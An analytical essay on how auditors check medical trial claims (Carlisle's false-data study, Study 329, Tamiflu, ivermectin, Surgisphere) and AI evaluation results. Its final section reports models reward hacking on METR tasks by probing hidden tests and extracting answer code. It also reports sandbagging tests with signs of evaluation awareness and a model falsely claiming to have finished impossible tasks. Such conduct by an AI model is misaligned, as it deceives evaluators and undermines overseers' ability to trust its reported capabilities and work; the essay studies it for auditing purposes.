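In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, looked for false data in all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual participant data (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 trials without one (2%). He counted problems such as copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, whether or not the researchers knew about them. He judged that false data invalidated 40 of the 153 trials, which he called "zombies".

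The gap between 44% and 2% is partly because false data are easier to detect in a spreadsheet than in a paper. A typical paper reported ten numbers about the patients at the start of the trial, the average and spread of five characteristics, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Averages hide repeated sequences that are visible in the cells. Carlisle also ran a statistical test for implausible starting averages, but it did not strongly flag 61 of the 73 trials with false data, so a journal that requested records only after seeing a suspicious average would have missed most of them.

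But the gap also reflects which trials the journal asked about. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when something had already made him suspicious, such as text copied from another paper or earlier false data from the same authors. From early 2019 the journal asked routinely, but only for trials from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. If false data were more common in the trials the journal asked about, their rate would be higher even if the spreadsheets provided no new evidence.

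It is fairer to compare all submissions before and after the policy change, with or without a spreadsheet. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials before the change (4%) and 61 of 212 after it (29%). Because both figures cover all submissions, the choice of which trials to request spreadsheets for can't explain the increase. If false data was as common in the earlier submissions as in the later ones, about 90 of the earlier trials contained it and the journal caught 12. Better detection probably explains most of the 25-point increase, since the share of submissions from China, where Carlisle found a high rate of false data, rose only from 15% to 23%.

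The 44% is less secure, since it rests on one editor's judgement. Carlisle knew who had written each paper and where, and he says his expectations may have magnified a bias against submissions from China and Egypt. He also missed some false data until a second or third reading, so the figure could be too low as well as too high. Later work at the same journal supports the general finding. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, report that 51 of the 62 trials labelled "concerning" were given that label because of false data, and that identifying such trials often depends on individual participant data.

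### Why the rates differ

| Study | Trials examined | Who got the data | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Trials with a published reanalysis | Mostly the original authors | A different conclusion about whom to treat | 13 of 37 |
| Naudet and colleagues | Published trials whose authors shared | Outsiders with no power over the authors | A contradicted main result | 0 of 16 |
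| Carlisle | Submitted manuscripts, many unpublished | An editor who could reject the paper | False data, serious or minor | 67 of 153 |

The last two rates can both be right because *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had already chosen their trials from a larger pool and put them through statistical review, whereas Carlisle examined whatever was submitted. *Anaesthesia* also published two of the trials in which he found false data, after their authors corrected what seemed to be honest, fairly minor errors.

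The two checks also catch different faults. Someone who recalculates an average from a carefully fabricated spreadsheet will get the published average. Naudet and colleagues used late-stage data that the trial teams had already cleaned and coded, and they warn that this made different results unlikely. They give the example of Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in adolescents, whose published conclusion did not hold up when it was reanalyzed from the original case report forms. They also checked only primary outcomes and suspect that safety results would reproduce less well.

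An auditor who only averaged a company's table of marks again would face the same limit.

How often reanalysis changes the findings also depends on the type of study. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* covers 11 studies that used a surgical registry, where patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Reanalysis changed the conclusions of seven. Registry researchers have to decide which patients to include and which differences between them to adjust for, and one study's sample size changed by almost half when someone else made those decisions.

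### Whether sharing policies lead to sharing

In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, proposed that authors make individual participant data public within six months of publication. After objections, in 2017 it instead required only a statement of whether and how they would share the data. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors*, looked at 487 trials in three leading journals that had adopted the rule. In 334 of the trials (69%), the researchers declared that they would share data, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. Researchers can also share through an archive or on request, so the others did not necessarily fail to share. Requests often fail, though, and Naudet and colleagues found this even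 where sharing was compulsory.

In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) compared 65 trials from before the committee's rule with 65 from after it and found no association between the rule and data sharing. Some journals ask for a data-sharing statement but don't enforce the requirement. *Data-Sharing Statements Requested from Clinical Trials by Public, Environmental, and Occupational Health Journals* found that 36 of the 134 journals that asked for a statement had published none in the trial reports examined.

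More recent evidence shows little improvement in data sharing. For *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, which pools trials of a fertility treatment, researchers requested the data behind 28 reports. They received data for seven and got no reply about 15. The current guideline for trial papers, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), asks authors to say where readers can get the data, but acknowledges that data from most trials are not shared. In *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, Naudet and his co-authors argue that the committee should make data sharing itself mandatory and enforce the rule.

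Authors respond quite differently to a request for data when they still want something from whoever is asking. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports on nine months in which the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for a trial's data as soon as it sent the manuscript to reviewers. Of 68 teams, 59 (87%) supplied it, although most of their manuscripts had said nothing about sharing. Six teams (9%) then wrote back to correct errors in their own papers, with no prompting beyond the request. There was no comparison group, so some teams might have found their errors anyway, but the result suggests that a request for data can improve a report before anyone examines the data. An AI regulator would have similar leverage if it asked for transcripts before a model's release, but much less if it asked a year later.

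### What people do with shared data

In *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, Ohmann, Moher and colleagues reviewed 98 studies and other sources on data sharing and found that nobody had requested most of the data on the sharing platforms. When people did request data, they usually wanted to explore a further question or combine several trials, and only rarely to reanalyse the original result.

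Demand has grown on at least one platform. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites an earlier count in which researchers had requested only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets on three platforms. One of the three was the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which mainly provides data from trials by the drug company Johnson & Johnson. By April 2024, researchers had requested data from 89.5% of the 459 trials available there (Ross 2024, *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*).

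The extra demand has not clearly led to more checking. In *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues traced publications up to December 2024 from 294 of the trials and found 1,699 further papers based on patients' records. About 77% pooled data from more than one source. The rest were secondary analyses, a category that does not separate checks of the original result from new questions. The trials' own investigators wrote 69% of the papers, and outsiders wrote the other 530. Ross says the replications so far have supported the original studies, but doesn't say how many there were. Johnson & Johnson funds the project.

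Checking is slow and earns little credit. Naudet and colleagues had to ask the authors for more information in 6 of their 17 cases. Several authors seemed happier to contribute to a pooled analysis than to a reanalysis, and one feared "naming and shaming", which may explain the preference. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a similar effort by Hardwicke and colleagues with 35 articles that had reusable data. They could reproduce 11 unaided and another 11 with the authors' help. In the remaining 13, they could not reproduce at least one number, although they reproduced 95% of all the numbers to within 10%.

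If AI companies simply put item-level outputs in an archive, researchers would probably use them mostly to study models, which is worthwhile but is not an audit. An audit would require someone to be responsible for checking particular claims.

### Reanalysts who want a particular answer

Many researchers who run trials worry about the motives of people who ask for their data. In January 2016 Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an editorial that became notorious for the phrase "research parasites". They wrote that some researchers feared outsiders would live off other people's data, or even use it to try to disprove the original investigators' conclusions. Many scientists objected because trying to disprove a conclusion is a normal part of science. The FGED Society, which promoted sharing genomic data, posted a letter of protest online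 after the journal declined to print it.

The insult obscured a reasonable statistical point, which is that someone who analyses a trial in enough ways can find an effect by chance. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a reanalyst tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one gives a "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, which lowers the figure, but a determined critic can try far more than ten. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for writing trial protocols, still mentions misuse by groups "with a particular agenda" as a barrier to sharing. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's investigators complain that a critical reanalysis seemed to lack a clear plan made in advance.

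The usual remedy is to register the analysis plan before seeing the data. YODA requires applicants to submit a statistical analysis plan, and Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* notes that the project posts their proposals publicly. The remedy works only if someone compares the proposal with the eventual paper.

Naudet and colleagues registered a protocol and departed from it twice. They had planned to call a result not reproduced if it differed from the published one by more than 2%, but after a few reanalyses they decided that this rule was sometimes meaningless and relied on clinical judgement instead. They may well have been right, but the change made the test more subjective. Because the original rule was public, readers can see the change and take it into account when they weigh the result.

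The original investigators are as free as their critics to search among possible analyses, and often freer. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall examined 209 trials and found that the primary outcome was adequately registered in 166, but the analysis plan in only 11. A rule that reanalysts must commit to a plan in advance would be fairer if it also applied to the original investigators. In AI, the company would fix its grading rules, exclusions and threshold before the test, and the auditor would fix the plan for regrading before opening the files.

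Registering an analysis in advance suits a recalculation better than a search for unknown faults. Carlisle could not have listed every pattern that might turn up in a spreadsheet, and an auditor reading transcripts can't predict every new way a tool might break. The auditor can instead publish the evidence, or show it to a second reader if it is confidential. Carlisle gave his reasons for each trial in an appendix and invited readers to compare their threshold for disbelief with his. Readers who disagree about whether a copied block of patients ruins a trial can still check whether the rows were copied.

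## Treatment studies that looked different once outsiders sought the records

Five medical disputes show more clearly than percentages like Carlisle's and Naudet's what reanalysts find and which records they need to find it. In each, outsiders wanted more detail than a published paper gave them, and what they got ranged from every patient's file to nothing.

### Whether paroxetine worked in Study 329

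In 1994 the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329, a trial in depressed adolescents. The 275 participants took the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in adolescents.

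Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the same trial and concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for adolescents with depression. They belonged to an initiative that asks companies to correct misreported trials and publishes its own account if they don't. They compared four kinds of document: the protocol, written before the trial began; the 2001 paper reporting the results; the clinical study report, whose appendices list events patient by patient; and the case report forms that doctors filled in during the trial. GSK had already put the clinical study report on its website, but it released the case report forms, about 77,000 pages, only after negotiation.

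The team needed only the protocol and the clinical study report to reanalyse whether the drug worked. The two main outcomes in the protocol were both based on the Hamilton scale, which rates the severity of depression. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was less than the 4 points specified in the protocol as the smallest difference that would matter clinically. The p-value across the three groups was 0.20.

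Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their efficacy figures and the company's, so nobody had miscalculated the main result. The 2001 paper's favourable findings came from four other measures that were not in the protocol.

Nine of the original authors defended those measures in a letter that Healy (2015) reproduced in *Study 329*. They wrote that the academics, not the sponsor, had added the measures before anyone knew which patients were on which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. They also pointed out that their paper had reported the negative findings. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) replied in *Study 329* that two of the added measures came from the Hamilton scale. They counted 19 outcomes added to the original eight, some after the researchers had learned which patients were on which drug, and said that neither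 GSK nor Keller's team had ever produced the analysis plan that supposedly covered them.

If a drug does nothing and a trial measures 27 outcomes, one or two would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Several could easily do so together, since they all measure the same patients' mood. A dated analysis plan would have largely settled the argument by showing when the researchers chose each outcome. More patient records would not have helped, because they don't contain that information.

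### How suicidal events became "emotional lability"

When a patient in a trial has a bad reaction, the doctor describes it in ordinary words. A coder then replaces the description with a standard term from a dictionary, and the report's tables count those terms. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary, under which its coders recorded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". A reader of the tables would probably have taken that to mean mood swings.

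Le Noury and colleagues went back to the doctors' words and coded them again with MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators now use. The coders did not know which drug each patient had taken. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour rose at each step back from the published paper:

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | p-value, paroxetine against placebo |
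|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

The last column applies Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to each pair of figures. The difference could easily be chance in the published numbers, but probably isn't in the reanalysts' numbers. Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests on harms, arguing that the trial was designed to measure benefits and that they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. Keller and his co-authors thought this a double standard, and they had a point, though the test favours their critics. The test result is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone could have tested dozens of other harms too.

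Part of the last increase also comes from events that occurred while patients were tapering off the drug, which the reanalysts included and the company's acute-phase count left out. The reanalysts acknowledge that other reasonable decisions about the taper period, and about three patients whose cases were debatable, would give different totals.

Keller and his co-authors objected that the MedDRA dictionary did not exist when they ran the trial, and that a better method invented later is no criticism of the old one. But the new dictionary did not introduce the idea of suicide. As Jureidini and colleagues replied, the interviewers had described suicidal thoughts and behaviour in their own words, and the company's coders had chosen the term "emotional lability". The change of dictionary also does not explain why the 2001 paper had five cases on paroxetine when the clinical study report, which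 used the same dictionary as the paper, had seven. When Keller's group cited a separate analysis that found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo, Jureidini and colleagues pointed out that it had relied on the 2001 paper, which had the lower count.

The way the 2001 paper grouped reactions also hid psychiatric harms. It listed psychiatric reactions under "nervous system", together with headaches and dizziness, which are common whatever people take. Under that heading, patients on paroxetine had 115 events, not quite twice the 65 among patients on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, patients on paroxetine had 61 events, about four times the 15 among patients on placebo. The paper also left out any reaction that affected fewer than 5% of patients. A coder who records agitation sometimes as anxiety, sometimes as nervousness and sometimes as emotional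 lability can push a common reaction below that cutoff without deleting anything.

Likewise, an auditor who receives only an AI company's labels, such as "refusal" or "harmful", can check that they were counted correctly and still not know what the model did.

### Reading the forms one page at a time

The reanalysts wanted the case report forms because some events in the patient narratives were missing from GSK's listings. The company gave them access through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time, which they nicknamed "the periscope". They could not print anything, write notes in the margin or prepare packets for several coders to read independently, and in practice only one person could do the work.

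The reviewers took about a thousand hours to read a third of the forms, those of 93 of the 275 patients. At that rate, one person working full time would have needed about a year and a half to read the whole set. At least a thousand pages were missing from the forms they read, with no pattern they could discern.

They deliberately chose the 93 patients whose forms they read. Of these, 85 had dropped out of the trial and the other eight had become suicidal, according to the clinical study report. This selection was a sensible way to look for harm, but nobody can extrapolate the results to the 182 patients whose forms they didn't read.

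The 93 forms contained 23 more events on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on placebo that no one had copied into the company's listings. The listings omitted 14% of the paroxetine events and 13% of the placebo events, so careless copying made paroxetine look less harmful than it was, but did so for placebo by about as much. Over half of the missing paroxetine events were psychiatric, compared with four of the ten on placebo. This difference may matter, although the numbers are small.

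Le Noury and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that an analysis of harms requires the case report forms. Most of the evidence that changed the assessment of harms was in the clinical study report, which GSK had already published, though readers had to look beyond its summary tables. The count of 11 suicidal patients came from that report, mainly from appendices that give the doctors' words for each event, and Jureidini and colleagues say that their findings on under-reporting do not depend on the 93 forms. The forms added detail and showed that the listings were incomplete.

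The reanalysts had conflicts of interest. Healy had served as an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse company documents in a class action over Study 329. They reduced the risk of bias by following the original protocol, coding blind and posting their data so that others could recode it. Keller's group argued that there is no generally agreed method for such a reanalysis, so nobody could claim definitively to have got it right. Healy agreed, and took this as a reason to let more people see the data.

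### What the reanalysis of Study 329 changed

Regulators knew the main conclusion well before 2015. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) quotes an officer of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who reviewed the trial in 2002 and judged that it "should be considered as a failed trial". Doctors had the published paper but not this assessment. That same year, according to the New York attorney general's office, US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, after a marketing campaign that cited Study 329 as proof of "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

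In 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty to misbranding Paxil for patients under 18 as part of a settlement that covered several drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. Prosecutors alleged that GSK had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article about the trial. The Department describes the claims it settled as allegations only, except for those covered by the guilty plea.

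GSK has never accepted that the article was false or misleading. In 2013 it wrote to the reanalysts that the article reflected "the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". When the reanalysis came out, a GSK representative told Quartz, in *Science said a popular antidepressant was safe for teens*, that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety because the risk of suicidality in adolescents was already widely known. That is partly true, as US antidepressant labels had carried a warning about the risk since 2004.

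The journal took longer to act. Its editor looked into the paper and decided in 2010 that no action was necessary. The journal first officially flagged the paper on 30 September 2025, with an expression of concern. Critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) credit a lawsuit filed three weeks earlier. The notice does not specify the concerns. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the plaintiff lacked standing, and the journal had still not announced the outcome of its review by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

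### Tamiflu: two analyses and two groups of patients

Governments have stockpiled oseltamivir (Tamiflu), an influenza drug made by Roche, in case of a pandemic. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, began asking Roche for its unpublished trial data in 2009, and Roche handed over full clinical study reports in 2013. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is based on clinical study reports from published and unpublished trials and on regulators' comments. The reviewers had decided not to rely on journal articles for the manufacturers' trials.

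The reviewers found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by less than a day. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recounts that they also concluded the drug lacked the specific antiviral effect it was designed to have. Roche disagreed with the review's overall conclusions and stood by the drug.

In 2015, with an unrestricted grant from Roche, Dobson and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled individual participant data from several trials. They found that the drug shortened illness by about a day in adults with laboratory-confirmed influenza, and also reported fewer chest complications and hospital admissions. Many readers took this as a rebuttal of Cochrane.

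The two results on symptoms are closer than they look. The Cochrane team averaged over everyone who entered the trials with flu-like illness, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Dobson and colleagues reported that average too, but emphasised the patients who actually had influenza. Suppose two-thirds of a trial's patients are infected, and the drug shortens their illness by 24 hours but does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is then 24 × 2/3, or 16 hours. Both figures are correct, and neither depends on hidden data, because Roche's reports recorded which patients had tested positive.

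A doctor who prescribes on symptoms alone should expect the drug to shorten symptoms by about 16 hours, compared with closer to 24 for a doctor who tests first. The finding that uninfected patients got no benefit also counts against Cochrane's view that the drug merely eases symptoms, since such a drug should help people with other viruses too. However, the Cochrane reviewers had a reason to distrust the results for the infected group. Laboratories identified some infections by a rise in antibodies. If the drug dampens that rise, some infected patients who took it will be wrongly counted as uninfected, and the groups being compared will no longer be the ones that randomisation created.

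Findings on hospital admissions are harder to reconcile because few people in these trials went to hospital, so small decisions about which trials and events to include can change the result. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval et al., 2023) pooled 15 trials with 6,166 infected outpatients and found no association between the drug and fewer first admissions, though the margin of error was wide. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava et al., 2025) found fewer deaths among 11,073 hospitalized patients when doctors gave the drug early. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, and Bai and colleagues call for clinical trials. Access to Roche's files could not have settled whether early treatment prevents deaths in hospital, because the trials in them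 had too few severely ill patients.

### One set of records and two teams

To make vertebrae grow together after spinal surgery, surgeons can use a collagen sponge soaked in the protein rhBMP-2 instead of bone grafted from the patient's hip. Early trials of the device, sold by Medtronic, reported few problems. Then the FDA warned of life-threatening swelling when surgeons used it in the neck, and a review of publicly available data put the risk of complications at 10 to 50 times the original trial estimates, according to *Failure or success of search strategies to identify adverse effects*.

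Medtronic responded by giving its trial records, including individual participant data, to the Yale Open Data Access project. Yale commissioned two teams, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University, to analyse the records separately. Both teams published their results in 2013.

The York and Oregon teams both found that the protein had no meaningful clinical advantage over a bone graft. York found that vertebrae fused more often with the protein, but that the improvement in pain was too small to notice. Oregon found that the two methods had similar success and saw no clear reason to prefer the protein. Oregon also reported a higher risk of cancer with the protein two years after surgery, although few patients developed it. York judged the evidence on cancer inconclusive.

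*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* describes how the York and Oregon teams' methods differed. Both teams analysed the same 11 randomised trials. The York team also asked the investigators of a trial without industry funding for their patients' records, and got them. York used that trial to assess benefits but not harms, because the investigators had recorded harms differently and without dates. The Oregon team had also identified the trial but did not ask for the data.

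York combined all types of spinal operation after finding that results did not seem to differ between them. Oregon analysed each type separately and decided that only two of the four had enough data to pool. York calculated a result for each trial and then combined the results, whereas Oregon fitted a single statistical model to the patient data from all the trials.

None of these choices is a mistake. If Yale had hired only one team, readers would have seen either a warning about cancer or a report that made little of the risk, and they couldn't have known how much the conclusion depended on who did the analysis. The second team roughly doubled the cost of analysis, which seems worth paying when a safety decision depends on a few rare events, as it often does with AI models, but probably not for every routine test.

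### Copied patients in an ivermectin trial

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people hoped that ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, would prevent deaths. An Egyptian trial, posted online as a preprint in 2020, reported an enormous benefit and heavily influenced several meta-analyses. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, read it for a class and noticed phrases that matched other publications. He and several researchers who specialise in finding errors then examined patient records that the trial's authors had put online. Dozens of the records appeared to be copies of others, and some patients had died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, and the lead author complained that nobody had consulted him.

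Later that year, Lawrence and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are inherently unreliable. Someone who pools trials usually takes the number of patients and deaths from each paper, and those totals don't reveal duplicated patient records.

A fabricated trial can substantially change a pooled result even when honest trials outweigh it. Suppose several honest trials together show no effect on deaths, and a fabricated trial that reports a 90% reduction gets a fifth of the statistical weight. Meta-analysts average the logarithms of the relative risks, so the pooled relative risk is exp(0.2 × ln 0.1), or 0.63, which is a 37% reduction in deaths. If the honest trials had a combined standard error of 0.25 on the log scale, this result would be statistically significant, with a z-score of about 2.1. A larger fabricated trial, or one that reported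 a greater reduction, would distort the result more.

Lawrence and colleagues proposed that reviewers request and inspect individual participant data for every trial, and that they exclude a trial or rate it at high risk of bias if its authors refuse. The rule would have caught the Egyptian trial. It would also exclude much honest work, since Naudet and colleagues got usable data for fewer than half of the trials they chose, even from journals that required sharing. Grading such trials "unchecked" would be fairer than excluding them, as long as reviewers report how the result changes without them.

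Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, reviewed four prevention trials and checked the raw data where they could. They suspected fraud in one trial, judged two others to be at high risk of bias, and did not give the fourth a clean rating. Ivermectin had no significant effect on laboratory-confirmed infection. A later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, pools 40 randomised trials and finds no significant effect on deaths, with or without the trials at high risk of bias.

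### Surgisphere, where the records never came

A preprint from April 2020 also contributed to ivermectin's early popularity. It reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who received the drug had died, against 18.6% of those who did not. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* explains that the figures came from a database owned by Surgisphere, a US company that reportedly collected electronic health records from hospitals around the world. The company's owner, Sapan Desai, co-wrote the preprint. The authors soon posted a version that compared matched patients, in which the death rate on ivermectin doubled to 1.4%.

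A month later, on 22 May, *The Lancet* published an observational study from the same database, comparing patients whose doctors had chosen their treatments. It reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and concluded that those given hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against COVID-19, were less likely to survive. France's drug regulator stopped hydroxychloroquine trials from enrolling new patients. The World Health Organization reviewed deaths in its own trial before deciding to continue.

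Outsiders became suspicious without seeing any records, partly because the paper counted more deaths in Australia than the country had officially reported. Desai's co-authors, who had not held the data themselves, commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing confidentiality and its agreements with hospitals. Three of the four authors retracted the paper on 5 June, two weeks after publication, as *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden* notes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also retracted a paper based on Surgisphere's data, and *Open science saves lives* describes the two as the best-known COVID-19 retractions over possible fabrication.

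Because of the refusal, only the owner could vouch for the numbers, and the other authors rightly decided that they could not leave their names on them. The records may still have existed and been accurate, and a company can have good reasons to protect patients' files. Similarly, an AI company's safety claims may be correct even if it refuses to give auditors its transcripts. But readers would have to take the company's word for them, so they should give those claims less weight than claims that an outsider has checked.

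A conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is bad, so the retraction of the *Lancet* paper did not show that hydroxychloroquine worked. On the same day, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that the drug did not reduce deaths in hospital patients, according to the chronology in *COVID-19 therapeutics*.

### Why these cases give no rate

All five cases became well known because something was in dispute. Reanalyses that confirm a drug company's figures seldom lead to a journal editorial or a lawsuit, so a list of famous cases would look much like this one whether bad records were common or rare. The 26 trials whose results held up on reanalysis in the studies by Naudet and others count just as much as evidence, though they are less interesting.

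The cases show that a paper in a leading journal with many distinguished authors can rest on data most of them have never seen, that correct totals can hide a misleading category, and that a regulator can know a trial failed while doctors keep prescribing from the published version. Outsiders often needed something other than the most detailed data. They needed the protocol to check the benefits of paroxetine, and a clear statement of which patients were in the average to check Tamiflu's effect on symptoms. Only in the ivermectin trial was the fault in the patdata records themselves, where even a full summary would not have exposed it.

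## AI test results that changed when the outputs were read

Surgisphere's auditors never saw the records they asked for, but many AI evaluators already have the transcripts because they ran the test themselves. In most documented cases where reading the outputs changed an AI result, an evaluator revised its own number. Cases in which an outsider read a company's outputs are much rarer.

### METR's time horizons

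METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. A program scores most runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people and AI tools then flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

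According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

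The correction made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous. METR has no obvious reason to want that, but a company testing its own model for dangerous abilities does. Every success the company reclassifies as cheating moves the score further below the threshold. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell whether those reclassifications were justified.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In a post that needed OpenAI's approval, METR gave three estimates, depending on what it did with the cheating attempts:

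| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can produce such different results because the success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks that would take an expert 20 hours. It solves 12 honestly, fails 24 and cheats on the other 24. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 12/60, or 20%, and 20-hour tasks are beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 36/60, or 60%, and 20-hour tasks are within its time horizon. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 12/36, or 33%, and is based on 36 runs instead of 60.

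Scoring attempts in which the model cheated involves a choice similar to the one about refusals. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

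Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates exceed that limit. It does not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

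METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's reading of the transcripts had undermined its own measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

The cheating was also evidence of how the model behaves, which a time horizon does not measure. METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less cheating, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

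### What GPT-5.5 wrote while it answered

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got a similarly puzzling result with GPT-5.5. One of its tests checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model learns that a high score might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release, which gives it a reason to score below 50%. GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also scored 100% on two other sandbagging tests, and was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of them.

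The reasoning traces complicated that result. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, in 52% of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning its good behaviour. The figure was 0% in the comparison condition, which gave the model no reason to underperform. In some traces, the model called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test.

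The score was still 99.6%, but it became weaker evidence, because a model that sandbags only when it detects no sign that anyone is checking would get the same score as a model that never sandbags.

The two percentages together are more reassuring than the 52% alone. If each sample is one question, the model got only 0.4% of them wrong. Even if all those errors were in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the error rate there would be only about 0.8% (0.4/48). So the model seems to have answered honestly whether or not it wrote that it suspected a test. Someone with the item-level records could calculate the actual error rate for those samples instead of an upper bound.

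The calculation leaves out suspicions the model never wrote down. Apollo Research (2026) says that reading the chain of thought, which companies share voluntarily, is a primary way to detect evaluation awareness, and it expects more capable models to hide their awareness better. Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol expressed less suspicion than its predecessor, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of being tested or that its awareness might be less visible. A lower count is therefore hard to interpret even with the full reasoning, and without the reasoning Apollo would have had only the 99.6% figure.

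In another test, Apollo gives the model an impossible programming task. Every attempt fails, so a pass rate would be useless, and the result depends on whether the model falsely tells the user that it finished. GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### What government institutes found in their own transcripts

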